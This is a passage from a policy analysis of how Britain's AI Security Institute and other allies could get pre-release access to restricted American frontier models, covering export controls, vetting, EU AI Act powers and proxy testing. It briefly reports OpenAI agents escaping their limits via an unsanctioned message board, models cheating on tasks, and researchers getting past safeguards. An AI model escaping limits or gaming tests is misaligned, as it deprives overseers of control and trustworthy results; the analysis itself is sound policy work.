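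Outsiders may not find out when a developer refuses. A parliamentary question in January 2026 was about whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan answered that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Which members of AISI's team could take part?

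If the developer agrees, AISI has to choose its testers. A hypothetical team has three members. Anna is a British citizen. Bruno was born in Brazil and became British in 2014, keeping his Brazilian citizenship. Priya is an Indian citizen who has lived in Britain for six years and has permission to stay indefinitely.

AISI could employ all three. Its recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says the institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Only some roles require security vetting. A Security Check usually requires at least two years of recent British residency, and Developed Vetting, which is needed for TOP SECRET material, usually requires at least ten. Priya could therefore probably get a Security Check but not yet Developed Vetting.

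AISI is stricter about some posts. Its 2025 advertisement *Research Scientist*, for a job on chemical and biological risks, accepted only candidates who could pass Developed Vetting, which it described as "largely restricted to UK nationals". Priya would not have qualified, regardless of her skill in biology. Another advertisement, reposted as IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, required a Security Check and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting.

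American export rules would restrict her less. A licence for AISI normally covers its permanent foreign employees, so all three could test an unclassified model from London. If they travelled to a secure room in the United States, showing them controlled technology would be a deemed export to the country where each had most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. That country is Britain for Anna and Bruno, and probably for Priya too, because her permission to stay is a form of permanent residency. If Bruno had been born British and become a Brazilian citizen last year, he would count as Brazilian. A letter like the one in June, which covered every foreign person, would stop all three.

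American arms rules do not cover commercial AI models, but negotiators might copy them. The rules are stricter about nationality and count every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, as well as permanent residency, so Bruno counts as both Brazilian and British, and Priya as both Indian and British. Under 22 CFR 126.18, a foreign organisation with permission to receive unclassified defence items may share them with its regular employees of other nationalities, inside its own country, if it takes steps to stop the items from leaking elsewhere. It can either rely on a security clearance from its own government, or check whether employees have substantial contacts in embargoed countries and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. Since 2024 the section has also let Britons with a second nationality receive some classified items if they hold a suitable clearance and work for an authorised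 user, which would help Bruno but not Priya.

British rules on foreign secrets also favour Bruno over Priya. Unless noted, the table assumes that each tester has a reason to see the material and the clearance it requires.

| Task | Anna (British) | Bruno (British and Brazilian) | Priya (Indian, settled in Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test an unclassified model from London under AISI's licence | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she is a permanent employee |
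| Handle unclassified American weapons data under section 126.18 | Yes | Yes, if cleared or screened | Yes, if cleared or screened |
| Read SECRET American test questions | Yes | Usually | Only with written American approval |
| Read TOP SECRET American test questions | Yes | Probably not | Almost certainly not; she also lacks the clearance |

An agreement that required a clearance for every test would exclude people whom the export rules allow to take part. AISI would be unable to use some of its technical staff even on tests that involved no secrets. It would be better to require a clearance only when the questions or findings are classified. American negotiators might resist, since they reportedly worried that other Europeans working for the British might see the F-35's source code. As a compromise, AISI could name the staff on each test in advance.

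### What could AISI do with the results?

Suppose CAISI lends AISI a SECRET set of questions about weaknesses in American power stations. AISI puts them to an unreleased model and finds that the model can shut down a controller that British power stations also use. The result would probably reveal part of a question, so originator control would apply to the result too.

AISI could not publish the result without American consent. It could still publish how the model performed on Zero Energy, which AISI built itself, if its promises to the developer allowed that. The report would then omit the most alarming finding, and AISI might not be able to tell readers that anything was missing.

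Ministers could read the finding if they had the right clearance arrangements and a need to know, but acting on it would be harder. If the United States had supplied the questions only to help test models, Britain would probably need permission to cite the result as grounds for restricting the model. Ministers also could not quote the result in Parliament.

Warning the power companies is the most urgent problem. The NCSC would want to tell every operator in Britain to protect the controller, but many of the engineers who would do the work have no clearance. American officials might prefer to wait until American power stations were safe, for much the same reason the White House gave for testing models first in September. British officials would know about a danger to their own grid but be unable to warn its operators.

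The two governments could reduce this risk by settling the wording of warnings before the test. Intelligence agencies already write unclassified summaries of secret reports for wider distribution. A summary might tell operators to disconnect a certain type of controller from the internet without explaining how anyone discovered the weakness. The agreement could also give American officials a deadline, such as 48 hours, to approve the summary or propose a different one. AISI could also keep some testers away from the American questions. If those testers found the same weakness with a British test, Britain could warn its operators without asking the United States.

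Sharing the result with a third country would need American consent too. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American institutes should give the rest of the international network. Thurnherr asks whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. The answers sort it into three groups:

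- The institutes should share evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute by default.
- They should decide case by case about detailed test methods, forecasts of future capabilities, and the results of pre-deployment tests once the model is on the market.
- They should not normally give the whole network results from before release, access to unreleased models, or company secrets such as weights. They might still share these with particular trusted allies.

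Thurnherr argues in part that companies might stop giving an institute their models if it shared their secrets too freely, and an institute that relies on voluntary access could do little about that. By this reasoning, Britain and the United States should keep the power-station finding between themselves before the launch. Afterwards, the other members might get a general description.

Thurnherr warned that the proposal would need frequent updating, and much has changed since. The network has a new name and concentrates on measurement methods, which belong in the group to share by default. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes, including the American one, now use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Britain's position has changed the most. Thurnherr assumed that the British and American institutes both had privileged access and would decide how much to share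 with everyone else. In 2026 the United States twice restricted Britain's access, so AISI itself now needs the exception that Thurnherr suggested for trusted allies.

### Could other allies join?

An agreement between Britain and the United States would give no rights to Japan or France. A third country would need its own permission from the United States to receive the model, and a security agreement if the test involved secrets. Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, for example, might not have a security agreement even with Britain, and unlike Australia and Canada they cannot rely on membership of the Five Eyes.

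Besides the paperwork, a small civilian institute would need cleared testers, an approved room and an approved computer system. AISI can get help with these from the NCSC and the British vetting system. An institute that a science ministry set up two years ago with 15 researchers might lack all three. Its government could lend it cleared staff from an intelligence agency, but they might know little about testing AI.

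Most of these institutes would do better to ask for an export exemption for unclassified tests. AISI's hacking tests use practice networks and its own questions. Other institutes could run similar tests remotely without using any American secrets, though they would still have to keep their accounts secure.

The EU's experience shows that legal permission may not bring quick access. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Brussels had been negotiating for access. ENISA's access became public more than two months after the American export controls ended.

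A special arrangement for Britain could also cause resentment. After the June order, the European Commission warned that American controls on Anthropic should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). An exemption for British testers alone would discriminate against testers elsewhere, but the negotiators could soften the objection by publishing the security standards AISI had to meet and letting other institutes apply.

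### Can the EU demand access to a model?

Unlike Britain, the EU has a law that compels access. The current *Article 92* of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises their developers, may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the act, if the information already gathered is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose. It must first consult a board of member states. The Commission can then request access, and the developer must provide it.

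The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access even if the model turns out to be safe.

Detailed rules followed on 10 August. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says the Commission may ask for source code, weights and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have, and may set the deadline. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, after checking their independence and security. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the test. That would keep the Commission's questions secret, which AISI can only achieve by negotiating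 with the developer.

On paper this is far more than AISI has ever had, but the Commission has started with requests for information. It sent the first formal ones on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacking incidents. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, the Commission will have grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. None of these accounts mentions a demand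 for access to a model.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to do the testing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

Lawyers also doubt that these powers apply before a model is released. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS thought Anthropic could probably have relied on this exemption for Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the European public. CMS added that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Stan (2026) disagrees in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writing that the Commission can evaluate models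 before release. CMS's reading fits the text of the exemption better. However, the Commission can still apply pressure in an urgent case by keeping a model off the European market while it investigates an apparent breach.

### What if Brussels demands what Washington forbids?

A complete American ban like the June order would make the conflict less severe, because the developer would have to cut off its European customers as well as European officials. The Commission would have less reason to evaluate a model that nobody in Europe could use.

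A narrower American control could put the developer in a worse position. Suppose the developer sells access to a model in the EU, and the Commission demands a copy of the weights within 20 days. The Commerce Department then issues an is-informed letter requiring a licence to send the weights to any foreigner. European customers can still use the model, so the Commission still has good reason to test it.

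If the developer sends the weights, it breaks American law and risks criminal and civil penalties. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €1.2 billion, assuming a worldwide turnover of €40 billion. The developer can apply for an American licence, but BIS would probably take far longer than 20 days to decide. It can also withdraw the model from the EU and lose the revenue from sales there, though the Commission might still fine it for refusing access while the model was on sale.

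The EU rules on access make no exception for foreign export controls. Developers must ensure that "technical or other constraints" do not seriously impede an evaluation, and an American order could count as such a constraint. The developer's best defence would be that it had no lawful way to comply and had applied for a licence at once. The Commission could accept this defence, because fines are discretionary, but it would not have to.

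The two sides might avoid the problem by choosing a different kind of access. The Commission's rules require access to suit the purpose of the evaluation. If officials wanted to know whether the model could attack a company's network, the developer could offer remote access with the safeguards off and keep the weights in the United States. The developer could suggest this during the "structured dialogue" that the AI Office can hold before it demands anything. Remote access would not work if Washington also treated it as an export, as it did in June.

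An agreement between Britain and the United States would not protect the developer from the European Commission, and it could weaken the developer's excuse for refusing the Commission access. If the developer had given AISI the same access under an American exemption, it could hardly tell the Commission that the request was impractical, and could only argue that US restrictions prevented it from complying. Britain would create a similar conflict if it passed a law to compel access, unless the law excused a developer whose own government had forbidden it to comply.

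## What would still make governments and developers distrust the arrangement?

An agreement could remove every legal barrier and still go unused. American officials would have to trust AISI to keep a model secure, developers would have to trust their own government not to punish them for sharing it, and Britain would have to plan for the possibility of losing access.

### Why does Washington want to test first?

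The senior official who defended the September request cited the wish to secure American systems first, and also told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic are "American companies", according to Stan. The companies' nationality explains why Washington can go first, but only the security argument gives an ally a reason to wait.

That argument depends on how a model finds flaws in software. Suppose a model reads the code of a popular email server and finds a mistake that would let an outsider read everyone's messages. To check that the mistake is real, it writes a proof of concept, a short program that exploits the flaw. The program that helps the server's maker write a patch can also help a hacker attack the server. Alex Stamos, a security executive, made this point about Fable 5 in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

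Whoever gets the model first can find software flaws before anyone else knows about them. Defenders need that time more than attackers do, because an attack can begin as soon as the exploit works, while a patch protects organisations only once they install it. A government with a few weeks' lead can repair its own servers before foreign hackers get a comparable tool.

A government that learns of a flaw in an email server can also keep it secret and use it to read a rival's email. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. If the NSA were using such a flaw and AISI reported it to the server's maker, the patch would shut the NSA out. The American officials quoted in the press have not given this as a reason to make AISI wait, so it remains a guess about their motives.

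The defensive reason justifies a short delay, long enough for American agencies to run the model on their own software and install the most urgent patches. But no system is completely secure, so an official who did not want to share could always say the work was unfinished. Limiting the delay to a fixed number of days would prevent that. The offensive reason could justify a much longer exclusion, since a secret flaw stays useful until someone patches it, but the governments could address that concern by agreeing how AISI would report flaws in real software, without denying it access to the model.

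Officials have also raised a practical objection. In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reports that a source told the *Wall Street Journal* this would use so much computing power that the government might struggle to use the model itself. That is a poor reason to refuse a test, which can use little computing. At the median cost in AISI's November test, 12 successful attacks on Zero Energy would use about $2,000 worth.

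### Could AISI leak a model or misuse it?

The fear of leaks is well documented. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the June order to a suspected breach, though it was unclear which organisation had got into Mythos or how. Anthropic had said in the spring that it was investigating possible unauthorised access, when around 50 organisations had the model, according to Futurism. Each new organisation with access adds passwords that could be stolen and employees who could be bribed. Giving AISI access would add to that risk, and its July security incident gave American officials a reason to doubt its controls.

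However, excluding AISI would not protect the most valuable target, the model weights, which the developer holds. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the *Guardian* that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, a spy would do better to attack the developer than a tester with remote access.

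A foreign government could also exploit test access. AISI works closely with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Any intelligence agency would want a model with its safeguards off as a hacking tool. British companies might also benefit. BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK are among those planning a "fully sovereign" advanced model, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Answers AISI collects from an American model could help train it.

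There is no public evidence that AISI has done either. An agreement could at least forbid any use except testing. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) suggests that allies who want the best models should accept common security standards, report incidents and limit what they pass on. American officials would still want a way to check that Britain was keeping its promises, ideally without reading AISI's test questions.

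### Is it reasonable to keep allies out?

The argument for restriction starts with concern about China. A leading model can help a rival's hackers, scientists and military planners, and the rival may be able to train a copy on the model's answers. Chicago Policy Review therefore proposes that the United States keep selling ordinary models widely but put the most advanced ones under "controlled, revocable access". Hosted models suit this approach because the provider can keep monitoring a model, change what it can do or cut off the user, whereas a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once the buyer has it.

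Hardware controls have also disappointed American officials. CEPA points out that China found other ways to get computing power and train capable models, which makes controlling the models themselves more attractive. Holding back a model for safety is not new. RUSI notes that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to give people time to assess it. A mistaken restriction is also easier to correct than a mistaken release. Washington reversed both of its 2026 restrictions within weeks, but it could not have recovered a stolen model.

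Critics reply that restriction damages the cooperation that safety depends on. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreigners, explicitly including allied safety institutes, does nothing to prepare the United States for an emergency that crosses borders, such as an AI-enabled financial crash. In such an emergency, governments would need evidence they all trusted and officials used to working together. Chatham House adds that restricting a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one.

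Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting access may also draw governments' money and attention away from patching and resilience. RUSI expects restrictions to push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Meanwhile, allied testing has helped defenders abroad as well as at home. In April, according to Fortune (2026), AISI publicly warned that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly defended systems and that more such models were likely. American companies could act on that warning as easily as British ones.

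Chicago Policy Review's principle would allow a government institute to have a model for only a few days, since remote access for a short test is about as easy to revoke as access can be, though the article does not discuss this case. The critics have not shown that a brief American head start harms safety.

### What do developers risk by cooperating?

Developers worry about theft too, and the risk may grow. RUSI expects outside testers to need deeper access as models become more sophisticated.

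The developer also risks being blamed for a test it did not run. AISI set up the July test, but the news website iTnews named Anthropic's Mythos 5 in its headline. Developers would still risk such embarrassment if they refused outside testers, because their own tests go wrong too. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, according to a parliamentary committee chair's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). An agreement could settle beforehand who monitors a test, who can stop it and who pays for any damage.

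A developer that fears its own government is harder to reassure. The US government can block a company's exports and is also a large customer. The Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Chicago Policy Review. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", making it the first American company to receive that designation, and the two went to court. On 5 June the president directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, Chatham House reports.

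RUSI argues that a company in Anthropic's position has little power to refuse a voluntary request, and that being a trusted partner of the US government may be worth more than staying independent. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

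These pressures are documented, but their effect on AISI is less certain. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was coordinating with the US government to reach more domestic and foreign partners, but it did not say that the government had told it to leave out AISI. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted the decision, and *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) reports that officials suspected the US government now had a say in AISI's access. Neither account comes from Anthropic.

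It would help if the US government promised in writing that giving a model to AISI would not count against a company applying for an export licence or a government contract. The October reversal suggested the government might take this position, but the public knows about it mainly from newspaper reports, and a developer's lawyers would want something firmer.

Britain could also frighten developers away. RUSI says AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI is a safer partner because it can't fine anyone. If Parliament gave ministers power to inspect foreign AI companies, developers might become more guarded with AISI even as the law required more of them.

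### What did the Five Eyes countries promise in August?

Shortly before the September dispute, Britain appeared to have won an American commitment. Home affairs and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), promised closer collaboration with industry, including "enabling timely access to frontier models". The British government published it on 28 August. Four days later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without having given it to AISI, and the White House request was public by the end of September.

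The communiqué doesn't say who would get access, though the pledge can be read as a promise to testers. The sentence is about working with industry, so it could mean banks and power companies, government agencies, or both. The access is supposed to "support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security", which is very close to the June executive order's wording on trusted partners. That suggests the ministers were thinking mainly of organisations that would use models to defend their networks.

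The communiqué does not mention testing institutes or access before release, and it does not define "timely". The ministers discussed which features of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, but announced no decision. The year's two restrictions came from the Commerce Department and the White House, which the ministers did not control.

The September request therefore did not clearly break the pledge. American officials could say that access after their own tests was still timely. A British official could fairly reply that access after launch would be too late for a test meant to help fix the model. To prevent this dispute, an agreement would have to name AISI and specify how many days before release it must receive the model.

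### How did allies react to losing access?

Responding to the June order, Canada's Prime Minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and others would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He linked this to Canada's wider dependence on the United States, which buys more than 70% of its exports. Canada's computing strategy commits billions to domestic capacity, including public supercomputers and commercial data centres (Sandle, 2026, *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever*).

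The reaction in Brussels was sharper. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the order took it away within days. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta executive, warned against relying on access that "can be switched off overnight by a foreign government", according to CEPA. In Britain, a parliamentary committee warned in July that foreign powers could remove access to important technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

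None of this was a break with the United States. In June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials for AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, who said governments would use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates official, wanted partners to help design the controls rather than have them imposed on them.

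Lutnick pitched the "trusted partners" scheme at the G7 summit, but CEPA warns that allies would compete for places on a list that Washington could change at will.

Domestic capacity would solve only part of the problem. A British model could keep a hospital running if an American supplier cut off access, but AISI could not use it to find out whether the next American model could break into the hospital's network. Domestic capacity would also be expensive, and Digital Watch observes that AI sovereignty is "easier to demand than to deliver".

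### Do formal agreements bind better than goodwill?

The United States has withdrawn access from countries that had formal agreements with it. New Zealand belonged to ANZUS, a 1951 defence treaty with Australia and the United States. In 1984 it elected an anti-nuclear government, which soon turned away an American destroyer because the US Navy would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut back the intelligence it shared with New Zealand, and in 1986 it suspended its defence obligations under the treaty. Full intelligence cooperation resumed only in about 2009.

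New Zealand lost access because of a policy that Washington disliked, not because it had leaked anything. Britain could have a similar dispute with Washington over AI, which better security at AISI would not settle. Butcher reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue international safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

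Ukraine lost access much faster. In June 2024 it signed a ten-year security agreement with the United States that included a promise of intelligence support. On 28 February 2025 Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled publicly at the White House, and within a week the United States had suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. It also cut Ukrainian users off from a government service that supplied satellite images taken by Maxar, a private company. The loss of these images is the closer parallel to AISI's situation, because AISI's access also depends on a commercial product. The United States agreed to resume intelligence sharing on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

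Other ties have survived serious quarrels. In 1956 American financial pressure helped force Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt, and in the 1960s Britain refused to send troops to Vietnam. The two countries kept sharing signals intelligence under UKUSA throughout. New Zealand also stayed in that arrangement after 1986, though it received less intelligence. More recently, Canada was in a trade war with the United States when their ministers met in Sydney.

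UKUSA probably lasted more because each side needed what the other collected than because of its wording. A written agreement had not stopped Congress from ending nuclear cooperation in 1946. AISI has something to offer too, since Bloomberg, as quoted by Stan, describes it as the world's best-funded government AI body. But the dependence is unequal, because the United States has its own testers and could manage without AISI for a month.

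Goodwill, on the other hand, has proved easier to repair than a treaty. New Zealand waited more than twenty years for a full restoration. In Britain's case, the White House dropped its September request after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately, according to the *Telegraph* report that Butcher summarises. On 3 December the government told MPs that AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing leading models before release, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

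A formal agreement would still improve on this, because a president would have to break it openly instead of having an official make a quiet request. Chicago Policy Review recommends keeping revocation as an emergency measure and not using it as a routine source of leverage. A written list of acceptable grounds would help to limit it to emergencies.

Unlike intelligence sharing, testing also needs protection against temporary suspensions. An ally cut off from intelligence misses some reports but receives new ones when sharing resumes. A suspension of testing could make AISI miss its only chance to test a model before release. The suspension of intelligence sharing with Ukraine lasted about a week, longer than AISI's entire November test of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the June order lasted 18 days. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that AISI may finish any test it has already begun,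 unless the suspension is due to a security failure in the test itself.

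## What could an allied institute learn without access before release?

An allied institute that can't get a restricted model before release can still learn something about it. American staff could run the institute's test on the model, or the institute could get a report from CAISI or the developer. It could also wait for the release, or test an open-weight model and estimate how far ahead the restricted model is.

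| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves unknown | Could it change the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American staff run the ally's test | How the model performs on the ally's own questions | What a tester would have found by following up a surprise | Yes |
| CAISI or the developer shares a report | Whatever its authors tested and chose to pass on | What they left out | Yes, if it arrives early enough |
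| The ally tests the model after release | How the released product behaves | What the model can do without its safeguards, unless the developer switches them off | No, though the developer can still improve the safeguards |
| The ally tests an open-weight model | Roughly what attackers can do with models that anyone can download | The closed model's own abilities and safeguards | No |

### Could American staff run the test for AISI?

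Suppose AISI sends CAISI 100 hacking tasks, the software that scores them, and instructions on which tools and how many tokens the model may use. CAISI runs the tasks on an unreleased model and sends back the scores. No British tester uses the model, so an order like the one in June, which restricted access to the models themselves, would probably not prevent this. CAISI would still need the developer's permission to share the scores.

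Neither institute appears to have announced such a test of a restricted American model. The nearest precedent is their joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on AISI's range The Last Ones. AISI could have tested that model without American help, but the exercise shows that the two institutes can agree on a test and how to report it.

If CAISI reported that the model solved 20 of the 100 tasks, AISI would have to trust that CAISI had tested the version the developer planned to release, switched off its safeguards, given it working tools and reported every attempt. A mistake in any of these could make a dangerous model look weak. Honest staff make such mistakes, as AISI did when it misconfigured its July test and Zero Energy.

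AISI could catch some errors by hiding tasks with known outcomes among the 100. Some would be easy enough for any recent model to solve, and others would be impossible. If the model failed the easy ones, its tools might be broken or its safeguards might still be on. If it appeared to solve an impossible one, either the scoring was faulty or the model had cheated.

CAISI could also run the tasks on a model already on sale, which AISI had tested in London. If that model solved a task 60% of the time in London but CAISI reported one success in ten attempts, the two set-ups almost certainly differed, because chance alone would produce a result that low only about once in 600 sets of ten attempts. These checks are much better at catching mistakes than deception, because someone hiding an alarming result could still report all the easy tasks correctly.

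Full transcripts would let AISI rescore the answers and see whether the model had refused a task, run out of tokens or struggled with a broken tool. AISI could also search them for behaviour nobody had thought to test for. But the developer might withhold the transcripts for fear of distillation, and American officials might treat some of the answers as exports. A transcript also doesn't prove which version of the model produced it.

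A British observer present during the test could check the model's version and settings. But she might need the same export permission as a tester in a secure room, and if the governments could get that permission, it would usually make more sense to let her run the test herself.

Even an honest test of this kind would work better for capabilities than for safeguards. A tester trying to get past a model's safeguards changes each attempt in response to the last refusal, so AISI can't write all the attempts in advance. CAISI could send back results each day and wait for new questions, but this would be slow, and AISI would probably not send questions that exposed weaknesses in British systems.

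### What would a report have to contain?

Giving an ally a report takes much less work than running a test on its behalf, but the ally then has to judge the testers' choices. A finding such as "The model is significantly weaker at hacking than its rivals" could come from a thorough test or from a single afternoon's work. The ally needs to know which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it had, what they compared it with and what they didn't test.

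*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives most of this information. Its ExploitBench test contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

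The report also explains why these figures could mislead. The testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the American closed models, which ordinary customers can't do. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run.

A third institute could check part of the report, because ExploitBench is public and the report includes a score of 24% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. If the institute got a similar score for GLM-5.2, it would have good reason to trust the 32% reported for Kimi K3. CAISI could make a report on a restricted model easier to check by including a public model as well.

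But this wouldn't reveal what the authors had left out. A developer has an interest in reporting favourable results, and CAISI may owe the developer confidentiality. AISI could reduce this problem by agreeing before the test which results it would receive, however they turned out.

### What did Britain learn about encryption in December?

In December 2026 the United States told Britain about a dangerous discovery made with AI. On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies did not say which encryption.

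Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA". The prime minister's office also backed the American assessment (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

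On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies had separately found weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government first. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Firmen finden Schwächen bei Internet-Verschlüsselung* (2026) reported that these discoveries had prompted the NSA's warning. Britain therefore learned of weaknesses found with unreleased American models, apparently without testing those models itself.

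The briefing allowed Britain's NCSC to reassure the public that there was no immediate threat and tell organisations to take its existing deadlines seriously. The NCSC still wants them to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers) by the end of 2030.

It is unclear whether British mathematicians checked the discovery or relied on the NSA's word. If the Americans shared the method, Britain could have checked it without access to either model, because a mathematical attack on encryption works or fails regardless of who found it. Most findings about AI models are much harder to check without access to the model. If CAISI told AISI that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests, AISI would need access to that model to confirm it.

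People outside government had even less information. They could examine separate research that Anthropic had published on 30 November, about a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. The NCSC said publicly that this work posed no threat to post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Independent cryptographers could check that claim, but they couldn't assess the secret discovery.

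The December briefing also does not show that Britain hears about every important finding. Britain knows about this one because the NSA decided to pass it on. The briefing concerned a weakness in encryption, so Britain would not have learned from it what else the models could do or whether their safeguards were ready for release.

### What could ENISA still learn in September?

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is an example of an institute that had to wait for access. At the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

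The June export order interrupted these plans. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, lists ENISA among the participants that lost access. But Agence Europe described talks about "future access", so ENISA may have lost an offer of access rather than access it already had. The Commission then had to negotiate with both the White House and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

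In July, still without access to Mythos 5, ENISA (2026) published initial advice on defending against attacks at "machine speed". Its sources included blog posts by security companies. An agency can give sensible general advice on that basis, but it can't tell a particular hospital or bank what the newest model would do to its network.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, The New Indian Express reported. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by then, but ENISA did not have it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

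ENISA's work could still be useful. Techzine reports that ENISA's access was limited to defensive use, which could include finding flaws in European software before attackers did. If ENISA found a gap in the safeguards, Anthropic could close it, as it did after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's protections. But ENISA could not influence the June release or prevent attacks that had already happened.

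It is also unclear which configuration of the model ENISA tested. The Next Web points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had described it. Results from a version with strict safeguards might be little help in judging one with looser safeguards, even if both were called Mythos 5.

Waiting for the release works even less well when the developer never sells the model in the ally's country. Mythos 5.1, for example, was not released in Britain, so AISI could study it only after Anthropic made an exception.

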